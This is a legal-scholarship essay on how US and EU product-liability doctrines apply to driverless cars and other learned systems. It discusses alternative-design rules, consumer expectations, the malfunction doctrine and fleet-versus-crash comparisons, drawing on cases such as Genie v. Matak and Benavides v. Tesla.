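In 2015 a manufacturer won a design defect case in the Supreme Court of Texas, partly on its safety record. Chief Justice Hecht wrote for six of the nine justices in *Genie Industries, Inc. v. Ricky Matak, Belinda Matak and Misty Sonnier*. The case concerned a light, portable lift that raises one worker up to 40 feet and has four removable legs, called outriggers, to keep it from tipping over. Walter Matak was working from the lift in a church when a church employee suggested moving it without bringing him down. A colleague raised two of the levelling jacks a few inches, the lift fell over, and Matak died. At trial, the jury found a design defect and assigned the manufacturer 55% of the responsibility.

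Texas requires the claimant to prove both that a safer alternative existed and that the product's risks outweighed its utility. Matak's family offered four alternatives, and the court criticised all of them. One would have lowered the platform automatically when someone released an outrigger, but the sudden movement might startle a person working with live wires. Another would have replaced two wheels with a block, which would have made a 1,000-pound machine much harder to move. The court called the evidence of a safer alternative weak but just sufficient.

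The family lost on the other requirement, that the lift be unreasonably dangerous. Genie had sold more than 100,000 lifts of this series, and customers had used them millions of times. The jury had heard of three similar accidents, none of which involved a lift fully raised to 40 feet. Hecht put the chance that anyone would try to move a fully raised lift at "one in millions" and held that no reasonable jury could find the requirement met.

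This case helps makers of learned systems less than it seems to, though they will probably cite it. Genie's record showed how rarely this particular accident happened, not how safe the lift was compared with ladders or scaffolding. In Hand's formula, the record was evidence of a small *P*. The equivalent for a driverless car would be how often cars of that model have driven into lorries, rather than their total injuries compared with human drivers.

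The danger was also obvious, and a sign at eye level warned of it. Hecht contrasted the case with one from 1998, in which Martinez tried to fit a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch rim and the tyre exploded. Even an experienced worker could make that mistake unknowingly, so the Texas court had left the verdict to the jury. The passenger in the lorry is more like Martinez, or worse off, since nobody outside the company could have known that the car might not see a white lorry. Strange errors also fit well with Justice Boyd's point, in his dissent in *Genie*, that even a relatively safe product may present a very high risk if its rare danger severely injures unsuspecting users.

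A sentence in the summary of Hecht's opinion could also rule out version B. It requires an alternative that would not have put other people using the lift at greater risk or made the lift more dangerous in different situations, and version B does increase the risk to two people. Earlier, however, Hecht quotes comment f and a Texas case that excludes only alternatives with an "equal or greater" risk. The summary probably means the same thing, but a manufacturer in Texas could argue for the literal reading.

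### Which states require an alternative

Twerski and Henderson reviewed the law of every state up to early 2009. They counted 25 jurisdictions that clearly require an alternative design in ordinary design cases, five by statute and 20 through court decisions. New Jersey is one of the five, although its statute also lets the manufacturer defend itself by proving that no practical alternative existed. The table gives examples of each approach.

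| Rule | Examples |
|---|---|
| A statute requires an alternative | Louisiana, Mississippi, North Carolina, Texas |
| Courts require one, at least in most cases | Alabama, Iowa, Kentucky, Minnesota |
| The test is consumer expectations, but courts still require one | Arkansas, Indiana |
| No general requirement | California, Connecticut, Illinois, Missouri, Nevada |

Nevada, for example, has long judged designs by consumer expectations, according to an opinion reprinted in CALI's *Design Defects (Socratic Script)*. In California, once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Waymo's cars drive in both San Francisco and Austin, so the same software error could lead to different trials.

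Scholars disagree about how many jurisdictions require proof of an alternative design, partly because they are counting different things. Twerski (2025) writes in *A Quarter Century After the Products Liability Restatement* that most jurisdictions have adopted the requirement, whereas Sharkey finds that the strict version has not spread widely and McWilliams found no consensus among the 50 states. Twerski and Henderson point out that Connecticut's highest court rejected the requirement in 1997, yet they could find no reported Connecticut case in which an ordinary design claim reached a jury without such proof. That doesn't show that the law requires it, because any competent lawyer who can show the jury a safer design will do so anyway. The formal rule matters most to claimants who lack such evidence, as people injured by learned systems often will.

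### Two bills on AI

Two recent bills would apply the requirement to AI. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products, which would settle the argument in *Garcia*, and it would let injured people sue developers in federal court. Its test for design claims largely copies section 2(b), but a claimant would not need to show an alternative design if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". A court could also infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause.

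The bill's clause on alternative designs refers back to its negligence claim, but a separate clause makes developers strictly liable for products in a defective condition, so a claimant could argue that the strict liability claim requires no alternative design. The bill gained two more sponsors in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk, but wtfvote.us' *AI LEAD Act* (2025) lists no action since the bill was referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. In August 2026, the only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) covered intimate images and deepfakes.

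State senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced Illinois bill SB3590, the *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act*, on 5 February 2026. As introduced, it would require a feasible and practical alternative that would not significantly impair the product's usefulness. It is more specific than the federal bill about what an alternative can be. The claimant could point to the "method of development", including training data, testing and fine-tuning choices, or to how the developer released the product. A "design" would include unexpected behaviours, so a developer could not argue that nobody designed the error. However, courts would presume that a product is not defective if the company had documented its testing, reduced and disclosed foreseeable risks, and met several other conditions. The claimant could rebut this presumption.

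*Mikolajczyk* confirmed that Illinois courts do not require an alternative design for other products. But the bill would leave existing claims in place, so someone injured by an AI system could avoid the requirement by suing under ordinary law.

### Claimants who cannot build a model

Critics have long complained that the requirement places too heavy a burden on injured people. Clune (2024), in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations*, points out that the manufacturer often holds the evidence about a design, a problem strict liability was supposed to spare claimants. Clune would keep the risk-utility test but let claimants everywhere rely on consumer expectations as well.

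The complaint is more serious for learned systems. An expert witness can bolt a guard onto a lawnmower and show the jury that it works. Producing a safer driving model would require the company's data, a great deal of computing power and some way to test it on millions of miles of driving.

The claimant does not have to build the alternative. Even in Texas, one of the stricter states, it need only have been "capable of being developed". Many alternatives also involve no new model. The passenger can propose a radar sensor or a hand-written braking rule. Someone injured in a closed freeway lane could argue that Waymo should have kept its cars on surface streets until they could recognise closures reliably, although this would have meant losing the value of the freeway trips. Claimants can also demand the company's internal records before trial. A developer normally tests several candidate versions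 before releasing one, so version B may already be in its files, along with its test results.

These answers work less well when the only plausible fix is retraining. The Texas court in *Genie* did not ask for a working prototype, but it dismissed the expert's claim that automatic lowering would have saved Matak as a bare assertion, and it wanted to know how each change would affect other users. In several of the Missouri cases that Twerski and Henderson collect, the claimant lost before trial because the expert's alternative was not reliable enough to go before a jury. An expert who proposes retraining would have to show that it would have corrected the error without causing worse ones elsewhere, and usually only the developer can run the tests needed to show this. Unless courts order developers to run those tests, or make them prove that no better version was feasible, claimants will lose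 some cases in which a safer model could have been built.

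## Defect as a failure to meet safety expectations

A claimant who cannot prove that the developer could have built a safer model may still win under the consumer expectations test, which applies whether or not a better design existed. The passenger in the lorry case could argue that nobody expects a car to drive at full speed into the side of a lorry in daylight.

### The case for judging by expectations

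Suppose a driverless car causes five injuries per billion miles through strange errors, each injury costs $2 million, and the manufacturer knows no way to prevent them. Where the law requires proof of a safer alternative design, the five people recover nothing. Under the expectations test, if ordinary consumers do not expect such errors, the manufacturer must pay $10 million, or one cent per mile. If the manufacturer passes this cost on to passengers, they can bear it far more easily than one injured person can bear the whole loss from a serious injury.

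The manufacturer would also have a reason to spend money looking for a fix. The alternative-design requirement gives it less reason to look, and perhaps a reason not to, because a fix in its files is the evidence that claimants need.

Another argument is based on how people rely on the car. Passengers in a driverless car read or sleep, and other road users assume it will stop where any car would. They drop precautions they might otherwise take because the car appears to make them unnecessary, so it seems unfair to leave them with the loss when it fails in a way nobody was guarding against.

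Almost nobody expects to be injured by a product. Masterman and Viscusi (2020) point out in *The Specific Consumer Expectations Test for Product Defects* that nearly every product injury goes against the buyer's expectations in some sense. If that were enough to establish a defect, the manufacturer would be liable for every crash, including those that no driver or machine could have avoided. Courts therefore have to decide which expectations count.

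### Which expectations count

The test comes from comment i to section 402A, under which a product is unreasonably dangerous if it is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer with "the ordinary knowledge common to the community as to its characteristics" would expect. For example, under the comment, good whiskey is not defective merely because it makes people drunk, but whiskey containing a dangerous amount of fusel oil is.

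Masterman and Viscusi count 15 states that use only the consumer expectations test for defects, 18 that use only the risk-utility test, nine that recognise both and eight that have some mixture.

California was one of the first states to combine the tests. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a loader tipped on sloping ground, and falling lumber hit the operator as he jumped clear. The Supreme Court of California held that a claimant could prove a design defect in either of two ways. One is to show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. The other is to show that the design caused the injury, after which the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court allowed the second way because consumers often have no idea how safe a product could be. Consumer expectations set a minimum, and a product that meets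 them can still be defective.

The same court narrowed the first route in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), holding that the expectations test applies only when everyday experience allows ordinary users to conclude that a design fell below minimum safety. The court's examples were cars that explode while idling at stoplights or lose their steering as they leave the dealership. In Soule's case, a collision had driven a wheel of her Camaro back into the floor and broken her ankles. Whether the wheel should have stayed in place was an engineering question that drivers never think about, so the court held that the jury should have weighed risks and benefits instead. Soule kept her award because the mistake had probably not affected the verdict.

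*Soule* also holds that when the expectations test does apply, the manufacturer cannot defend itself with expert evidence that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In California, a manufacturer would therefore have trouble answering the lorry passenger with figures showing that human drivers injure five times as many people.

Both sides will therefore dispute whether the test applies. The manufacturer will call the crash a problem of low-contrast object detection, which sounds like the wheel in *Soule*. The passenger will say the car did not stop for a lorry. The passenger should win this argument, because *Soule* does not exclude a product merely for being complicated. The test depends on whether ordinary people can judge the failure, and they can judge this one without knowing anything about neural networks. They would have much more trouble judging a car that hits a cyclist at night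 after another vehicle forces it to swerve.

A recent California case shows how the argument can fail. *The consumer expectations test does not apply to a toddler's operation* (Axelrad, 2026) describes *Harcourt v. Tesla*, in which a two-year-old climbed into a parked Model X and drove it into his mother. She relied only on consumer expectations. The Court of Appeal held in March 2026 that an unexpected injury was not enough, and that she had identified no objective feature of the car that was defective or missing. According to Notice Registry, the trial judge had thought that ordinary consumers could not form minimum expectations about such an unusual event, particularly with such a complex car. The lorry case is different because stopping for other vehicles is an ordinary part of driving, but a manufacturer could still cite *Harcourt* to argue that the passenger must identify a faulty feature.

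The test also does not always spare claimants the cost of an expert. Masterman and Viscusi cite *Show v. Ford*, in which a claimant with no expert witness argued that a car rolled over too easily. The court ended the case before trial because jurors could not judge a car's stability from experience. Insurance Journal (2026) reports a similar result in a claim about a Tesla touchscreen. The lorry passenger would have a better chance without an expert than either of these claimants, but going without one would still be unwise.

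Florida's highest court gave the strongest judicial defence of the consumer expectations test in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), a case brought by a man who developed cancer after working around asbestos products. The court refused to make claimants prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. It reasoned that this would burden them more than negligence law does, when strict liability was meant to lighten their burden. It also observed that manufacturers shape what consumers expect by how they present their products. Claimants in Florida may still offer an alternative design as evidence.

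### Inferring a defect from the failure

The malfunction doctrine also does not require an alternative design. Under Section 3 of the Third Restatement, a jury may infer a defect if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from one and was not caused solely by something other than a defect present at the time of sale.

In Florida the doctrine is named after *Cassisi v. Maytag*, a 1981 case. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026) reports that it recently helped a claimant, Robert Hetsler, win $103 million from Ford. Hetsler said he was asleep in a modified Mustang with the engine idling when it exploded, and he lost both hands. Experts never established the cause. A Florida appeals court upheld the award in July 2026, but mainly because it found Ford's arguments inadequate and misleading, so the ruling offers only weak support for the doctrine.

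Most malfunctions result from manufacturing defects, but section 3 also covers design defects, so it need not exclude learned systems. A comment to the section gives the example of an aircraft whose wings fall off in normal flight because of a mistake in its design. The claimant should not have to pay to find out whether the fault lay in the design or the manufacturing, since the failure itself is enough evidence of a defect.

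Suppose a driverless car enters a freeway lane closed off by cones and injures a road worker. If a person had been driving, the most likely explanation would be carelessness, and nobody would infer a defect in the car. Here the product does the driving, so a careless driver can't be the explanation. The worker would still have to address other possible causes, such as a badly marked closure, a sensor damaged after the car went into service, or another vehicle that pushed the car across the line. The car's logs could rule out most of these. If seven cars made the same mistake on one day, as Waymo's did in May 2026, a damaged sensor would be a very unlikely explanation.

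The inference of a defect depends on how clear the situation was. Driving between cones into a well-lit work zone looks like a failure of basic function. Overtaking a police car during a traffic break is weaker evidence of a defect, because human drivers who have never seen the manoeuvre may also misunderstand it. The requirement that the defect existed at the time of sale is also hard to apply when a company keeps its cars and updates their software every few weeks. A court would probably have to examine the version running at the time of the crash.

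The worker may not need the doctrine to show that something was wrong, since Waymo's own recall reports describe the fault. The doctrine would help mainly by sparing the worker from proving that another version of the software would have stayed out of the lane without causing worse crashes elsewhere.

### Geistfeld's "perfection tax"

Mark Geistfeld warns in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (July 2026) that if courts apply the malfunction doctrine to AI too readily, every crash could count as a malfunction. He argues that the Third Restatement treats malfunctions, like manufacturing defects, as departures from what the manufacturer evidently intended. This test works for an airbag, which the maker designs to inflate when sensors detect certain physical triggers. An airbag that inflates as specified has not malfunctioned, even if the passenger is hurt.

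Geistfeld argues that developers usually code an AI safety measure as a goal, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". The maker therefore intends the safe outcome. Any crash departs from that intention and is a malfunction, so the maker is strictly liable however carefully it designed the system. Geistfeld calls this liability a "perfection tax" because it penalises makers for adding imperfect safety measures.

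For example, two companies might sell cars that each injure 20 people per billion miles. One specifies that its braking system must avoid all collisions. The other specifies that its system must brake for objects above a certain size within a certain distance. On the reading Geistfeld criticises, the first company pays for all 20 injuries. The second pays only when its system misses an object that fits the specification, so it benefits from having set a less demanding one.

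The danger is real in theory, but courts can easily avoid it. Training typically penalises a driving model for crashes rather than making it obey a rule against them, and it also rewards progress, comfort and obedience to traffic law. The maker can therefore say that it intended a balance. A court can also treat the finished weights as the design, in which case a car running the correct weights has not departed from its design.

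In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about Autopilot, the claimants suggested that mistakes in developing AI might count as manufacturing defects. In its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida rejected this argument as "specious" because the claimants had no evidence that the software in that particular car differed from what Tesla intended.

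Geistfeld proposes returning to the original meaning of section 402A. Building on work by the legal scholar Michael Green, he argues that the section created a kind of warranty in tort law against malfunctions that frustrate consumer expectations. This warranty is free of the limits of contract law, under which a seller may disclaim a warranty or owe nothing to someone who did not buy the product. On this reading, a product malfunctions when it performs more dangerously than consumers expect, whatever the maker intended. Consumers who have received an adequate warning of the inherent dangers do not expect perfection, so a crash would not by itself show a defect.

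One objection is that a warning could excuse a fault that the maker could have fixed. If a company told customers that its car "may occasionally fail to detect large vehicles", a customer injured by such a failure could hardly claim to be surprised. The tort warranty does not allow disclaimers, but such a warning would have much the same effect as one.

American courts disagree about whether a warning can keep a product from being defective. Masterman and Viscusi describe a Washington case in which a baby in a walker pulled a kettle down by its cord. The manufacturer won because its instructions had told parents to supervise the child and avoid hot surfaces. The Supreme Court of Kansas, by contrast, refused to hold that a warning label prevents a product from being defective. Likewise, according to a comment in the Third Restatement, a warning is no substitute for a safer design that the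 maker could reasonably have adopted.

A warning is also a weak defence against claims by people who never receive it, such as the lorry passenger. California has allowed bystanders to bring strict liability claims since 1969, partly because they have no chance to inspect a product or choose a safer one. A warning to the car's owner should therefore not lower the level of safety that other road users may expect. Even the owner would learn little from a general statement such as "this car crashes once every two million miles", because it doesn't mention the problem with white lorries.

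Geistfeld's remedy is most convincing as protection against liability for unavoidable crashes. A state could keep it from excusing avoidable crashes by also allowing a risk-utility claim, as California does. An injured customer who had read the warning could then still win by showing that a better design was available.

Geistfeld's views may influence courts, because the American Law Institute chose him and Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale as reporters for its project on AI liability. The Institute's council approved the project in October 2024, according to the Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. Its advisers include judges, scholars such as Sharkey, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. According to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the project covers bodily injury and property damage but not harms such as defamation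 and copyright infringement. It will produce principles rather than a Restatement, because Geistfeld thought there were too few decided cases to restate. Only members and participants have access to the project's drafts, and Geistfeld's article does not represent the Institute's position.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The largest test so far of what people may expect from a learned driving system involved Tesla's Autopilot, which needed a human driver. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot engaged near Key Largo, Florida. He was pressing the accelerator, which took the car to 62 miles per hour, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

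The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not brake or sound an alarm. Tesla replied that it had designed the emergency brake for vehicles ahead in the same lane, not for the side of a parked one. The claimants' experts argued that Autopilot was defective because it worked on roads it was not meant for and did too little to keep drivers attentive. In three months, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention, each of which disabled the system. He had often restored it by stopping the car and putting it back into drive.

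In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom allowed the design and warning claims against Tesla to go to trial. She set out both of Florida's tests, consumer expectations and risk-utility, without choosing between them. The claimants had evidence for both, arguing that Tesla had led consumers to expect protection from careless driving and pointing to Cadillac's Super Cruise, which already did not operate on unsuitable roads. The case is therefore weak evidence that juries will find a driving system defective on consumer expectations alone.

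Tesla's claims about average safety helped the claimants by raising the expectations against which a jury could judge the car. Before the crash, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had said that cars with Autopilot were "safer than human drivers" and that Autopilot could have saved about half a million people if everyone had had it. The company also published a report that appeared to show far fewer crashes with Autopilot than without. Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn McGee because the danger of not watching the road was obvious. Bloom answered that, after such claims, an ordinary consumer might reasonably trust Autopilot to avoid a collision.

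The claimants also attacked the statistics. At trial, according to Electrek, the statistician Mendel Singer testified that Tesla had corrected its safety report in January 2023 after finding errors. The corrections mainly affected the figures Autopilot was compared with and hardly changed the crash figures with Autopilot on. A Tesla engineer testified that the company had not documented safety statistics in Autopilot's early years, Law360 reports. Even accurate figures would have been hard to interpret, because the human driver was supposed to catch the system's mistakes. Tesla's manual also said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was for highways and other limited-access roads, where there are fewer crashes per mile anyway.

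In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee, who had already settled, 67%. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the compensatory damages against Tesla as $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. These sums are Tesla's share of about $129 million in total losses. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that the victims were unusual because most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the Tesla's driver.

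Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) supports Tesla. It argues that no ordinary consumer in 2019 would have expected a Model S to restrict where a driver could use such a system, watch the driver with a camera or brake for obstacles outside the lane, because few cars did any of these things at the time. It adds that braking for such obstacles could cause false alarms and rear-end collisions.

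The first of these arguments is partly beside the point, because the test concerns how safely consumers expect a car to perform, and they need no opinion about which features make it safe. Requiring them to expect a particular feature would in effect bring back the alternative-design requirement. The brief argues more persuasively that an ordinary driver who was pressing the accelerator would not have expected the car to take over and stop, though the manufacturer of a car with no human driver could not use that defence.

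Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). That limit would reduce them from $200 million to about $128 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

### The European test

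European law also judges products by safety expectations, but the standard is what people are entitled to expect. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive it replaces. Member states must write the new rules into national law by the same date, and on most points those laws may be neither stricter nor more lenient than the Directive.

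Under article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, and several of those the article lists matter particularly for learned systems:

- how the maker presented the product, including its instructions
- how any ability to keep learning after release affects the product
- when the product left the maker's control, which may be long after the sale if the maker keeps updating it
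- any recall or other safety intervention
- for a product whose purpose is to prevent damage, any failure to fulfil that purpose.

The last factor resembles the perfection tax. An automatic emergency brake exists to prevent crashes, so a crash it fails to prevent counts against it. But this is only one of many factors and does not establish a defect by itself. The factor also fits a braking system better than a whole car, whose main purpose is transport.

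The Directive's preamble states that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, which is a stricter position than Geistfeld's. It also states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. A developer therefore cannot avoid liability merely by saying that the system learned the error on its own. However, the existence of a better product does not by itself prove a defect, and in most countries the manufacturer has a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect.

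Article 10 makes a defect easier to prove. A court must presume a defect if the maker refuses to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if an "obvious malfunction" caused the harm in foreseeable use. The preamble gives the example of an exploding glass bottle. A car that drives between cones into a group of road workers seems nearly as obvious, but courts will have to decide whether it qualifies.

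A further presumption applies in cases of great technical complexity. If proving a defect would be excessively difficult even after the maker has disclosed its evidence, the claimant need only show that a defect is likely. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and claimants need not explain how an AI system's characteristics make a defect hard to prove. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. These presumptions give someone who cannot retrain a driving model a large advantage over a claimant under section 2(b) in the United States.

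### Whether failure rates and benefits count

Article 7 keeps the central idea of the 1985 directive, so older cases still matter, but they conflict on what people are entitled to expect. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), 114 people in England had contracted hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some blood carried the infection, but for much of the period they had no way to screen for it. Mr Justice Burton held that the public was entitled to expect clean blood. He treated both the impossibility of avoiding the risk and the benefit of transfusions to society as irrelevant, because considering either would bring back the questions about fault that the directive was meant to remove.

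*Gee v DePuy* (2018) concerned metal hip implants, which can shed debris that damages the surrounding tissue. Mrs Justice Andrews rejected the argument that this tendency was itself a defect. All artificial hips can fail, so the question was whether this one failed materially more often than comparable hips. The claimants could not prove that it did, so they lost. Andrews also disagreed with Burton, holding that a court may, in a suitable case, consider a product's benefits and whether its maker could have avoided the risk.

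The EU's Court of Justice considered pacemakers and implanted defibrillators in *Boston Scientific* (2015). The maker had found that some devices in certain series might fail, but nobody had shown that the ones in the patients in the case were faulty. The court held that patients may expect an especially high level of safety from devices their lives depend on. If a series has an abnormal potential to cause harm, a court may treat every device in it as defective.

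| Case | Comparison with other products | Benefits and avoidability |
|---|---|---|
| *A v National Blood Authority* | Relevant to a product's standard design, but no excuse for infected blood | Irrelevant |
| *Boston Scientific* | An abnormal potential for harm makes the whole series defective | Not decided |
| *Gee v DePuy* | Central | Can be relevant |

The blood case helps the lorry passenger less than it first appears to. Burton was dealing with infected bags among many clean ones, whereas every driverless car of one model has the same weakness. Burton accepted that, when a whole product line shares a fault, comparing it with other products could help. *Boston Scientific* is a closer match for shared software. If one car of a model has a dangerous fault, it is reasonable to treat every car running the same version as defective, though the court did not say how large a risk must be to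 count as abnormal.

*Gee* could favour either side, depending on the comparison. In *Hastings v Finsbury Orthopaedics* (2022), another claim about metal hips, both sides agreed before the UK Supreme Court that the hip should be compared with the products surgeons would otherwise have used. For a driverless taxi, the nearest equivalent is a car with a human driver. A taxi that injures a fifth as many people would easily compare well with that, but it might compare badly with other driverless cars. Burton and Andrews were both trial judges, and the Supreme Court did not have to choose between their approaches because the parties in *Hastings* agreed on the test.

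### When people do not know what to expect

Critics of the expectations test object that most people have no settled idea of how safe an AI system should be, and that those who do may have got it from advertising. The objection is serious for new kinds of task, since few people could say how often a program that reads scans could acceptably miss a small tumour. Nguyen thinks that Australia's version of the test, which derives from the 1985 directive, needs to be redesigned to deal with AI.

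The objection that people don't know what to expect of an AI system is weaker for familiar tasks. People know what safe driving looks like, and can expect a car to stop for a lorry without understanding machine learning. Courts can apply the consumer expectations test to such failures and the risk-utility test to the rest, which is roughly the approach in *Soule*.

Masterman and Viscusi suggest instead limiting the test to whether a product increased a risk that consumers expected it to reduce, and using risk-utility where consumers had no such specific expectation. People may not know how much safer an automatic brake should make them, but they expect it to prevent crashes rather than cause them. A brake that stops the car under a bridge and causes a rear-end collision would fail this test, while one that fails to detect a white lorry might pass, since it leaves the driver no worse off than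 having no automatic brake. The proposal is harder to apply to a complete driverless car, which reduces the overall risk of crashes but causes the one that injured the claimant.

Inflated expectations are less of a problem when the maker created them. According to Bloom's order, Tesla's own surveys found that many consumers wrongly thought "Autopilot" meant that the car could drive itself. If a company profits from such a belief, it is fair to hold the company to it, as the reasoning in *Aubin* suggests. But expectations can also come from films and news stories about AI, which the maker does not control.

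Expectations can also fall too low. After months of news about driverless cars entering closed lanes, an ordinary consumer might well expect them to do it again. If the test depended on what people actually expect, the fault would become less of a defect each time it recurred and was reported. The European wording avoids this because it refers to the safety people are entitled to expect, which can be higher than what they do expect. But a judge then has to decide what they are entitled to, and for a driverless car that depends largely on whether the judge compares it with a human driver, another driverless car or a standard of its own.

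## Comparing the machine with people: the whole record or the single crash

The lorry passenger's case could depend on which comparison the court makes. Over a billion miles, the car injures a fifth as many people as human drivers do, but on the day of the crash it did worse than almost any of them would have. Some scholars think a court should judge the car on its whole record, and others on the single drive.

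### The case for judging the fleet

In *Robot Liability* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2018), Gerhard Wagner of Humboldt University argues that liability should move from users to manufacturers. The same algorithm drives every car in a fleet, and the manufacturer decides how it behaves and may be the only party able to prevent crashes. But Wagner rejects the test of whether a human driver would have avoided the crash. Algorithms avoid many crashes that people cause, and the crashes they still cause differ from those that people cannot avoid. A court that applies this test one crash at a time therefore sees a distorted sample. It does not hear from the 80 people per billion miles whom the imagined car spares, because they do not know they were spared.

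Mark Geistfeld had already turned a similar premise into a detailed rule in 2017. Geistfeld argued that a single driver in effect guides the whole fleet, so a court should evaluate a crash using the fleet's data, whatever the circumstances of that crash. The manufacturer would have to show through testing before sale that the fleet is at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles, and warn buyers about the remaining risk. Insurers could use the fleet's data to calculate an annual premium for the car, and the manufacturer could meet its duty to warn by disclosing that premium. This is sensible, because most buyers can compare a premium of $600 with one of $1,200, while few can interpret a crash rate per million miles.

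A manufacturer that met both duties would not be liable when a fully functioning car crashed. It would still be liable for broken hardware, programming errors, most hacking, unsafe deployment and designs that treat bystanders worse than customers. Geistfeld wanted federal regulations to include both duties, so that manufacturers would face the same obligations in every state.

Waymo's cars would pass the twofold margin, since their reported rate of injury crashes is between five and six times lower than the human benchmark. The campaign group Families for Safe Streets would set a higher bar for letting driverless cars on the road at all. In Streetsblog SF's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026), the group says they must be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average and never worse in any "operational design domain", meaning a set of conditions in which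 the maker allows the car to drive itself, such as freeways or clear weather. Waymo's cars would fail the tenfold margin for injury crashes but pass it for serious ones. Nobody can yet say whether they would pass on freeways, because there is no human benchmark for them.

Geistfeld's rule requires the evidence before sale, which is feasible for injuries but not for deaths. By the rule of three, a test fleet with no injury crashes would need about 1.6 million miles to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was below half of Waymo's human benchmark. A fleet that crashed as often as Waymo's does now would typically need about five million miles to show the same. To show a death rate below half the American average, a fleet would have to drive 550 million miles without a death. A manufacturer could therefore meet the rule for injuries while its cars' death rate remained unknown.

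Ryan Abbott, a professor of law and health sciences, gives the record a smaller role. Under Abbott's 2018 proposal, a manufacturer that proves its machine is safer than a reasonable person would face liability only for negligence instead of strict liability. The court would then examine what the machine did instead of how the company designed it. For a driverless car, Chagal-Feferkorn notes in *Am I an Algorithm or a Product?*, this could mean comparing its actions with those of a reasonable human driver. Abbott argues that because human drivers are liable only for negligence, a stricter rule for safer machines discourages the switch to them. Once machines are reliably safer, Abbott would also hold people to the machines' standard of care.

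Abbott's proposal would help the manufacturer less than Geistfeld's. Under Abbott's, the good record only determines which rule applies, and the court still has to judge the single crash. The lorry passenger would probably win, because a reasonable driver would have braked.

### What it costs to pay for every crash

The main practical argument for judging the fleet as a whole is that liability for single crashes might lead manufacturers to delay driverless cars or never sell them. Marchant and Lindor (2012), in *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System*, cite a federal study of 5,471 crashes in which investigators attributed 5,096 mainly to the driver and only 130 to the vehicle. Without a driver, nearly every injured person will sue the manufacturer.

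Marchant and Lindor also doubt that the risk-utility test will protect manufacturers much. After a crash, an expert can almost always name a small adjustment that would have prevented it. The cost of that adjustment looks trivial next to a death, so the manufacturer will usually lose the comparison. In principle, the court should consider only what the manufacturer knew beforehand, but most crashes will come from situations that nobody anticipated, and jurors will find it hard to ignore what the crash revealed.

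If driverless cars injure 20 people per billion miles and human drivers injure 100, delaying driverless cars causes 80 more injuries for every billion miles that people drive instead.

Making manufacturers liable for every crash would not obviously cause that delay. Suppose each injury costs $2 million and that courts would blame careless driving for 60 of the 100 injuries that human drivers cause per billion miles. Human drivers or their insurers then pay $120 million, or 12 cents a mile. A manufacturer that paid for all 20 injuries its cars cause over the same distance would pay 4 cents a mile. It could add this to the price of the car, and the customer would still save money by no longer needing insurance against careless driving.

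The argument therefore depends on some further problem. Marchant and Lindor suggest one possibility, that buyers undervalue products that reduce future risks and so may resist the higher price even when it saves them money. Juries may also award far more than an injury costs. In *Benavides*, the punitive damages were nearly five times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. Much of the benefit of a safer car also goes to pedestrians and other drivers, who pay nothing towards it. The economists Herbert Dawid and Gerd Muehlheusser (2022) modelled a single manufacturer that sets its prices and invests in safety over time, and found that stricter liability can slow both the spread of driverless cars and the overall improvement in their safety. The result shows that the worry is coherent, but a market with competing manufacturers may behave differently.

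### The case for a human driver's duty of care

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, would instead apply the ordinary law of careless driving to the machine. In testimony to Congress, Koopman (2023) used the term "computer driver" for driving software, whether or not it needs a person standing by to take over. Under his and Widen's proposal, a computer driver would owe other road users the same duty of care as a human driver, and the manufacturer would pay when the software breached that duty.

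The lorry passenger would then only have to show that a careful driver would have braked. The passenger would not need to find an alternative design, hire an expert on neural networks or obtain the company's training data. Similarly, a person who runs a red light is negligent whatever was going on in their head, and the injured party does not have to explain it.

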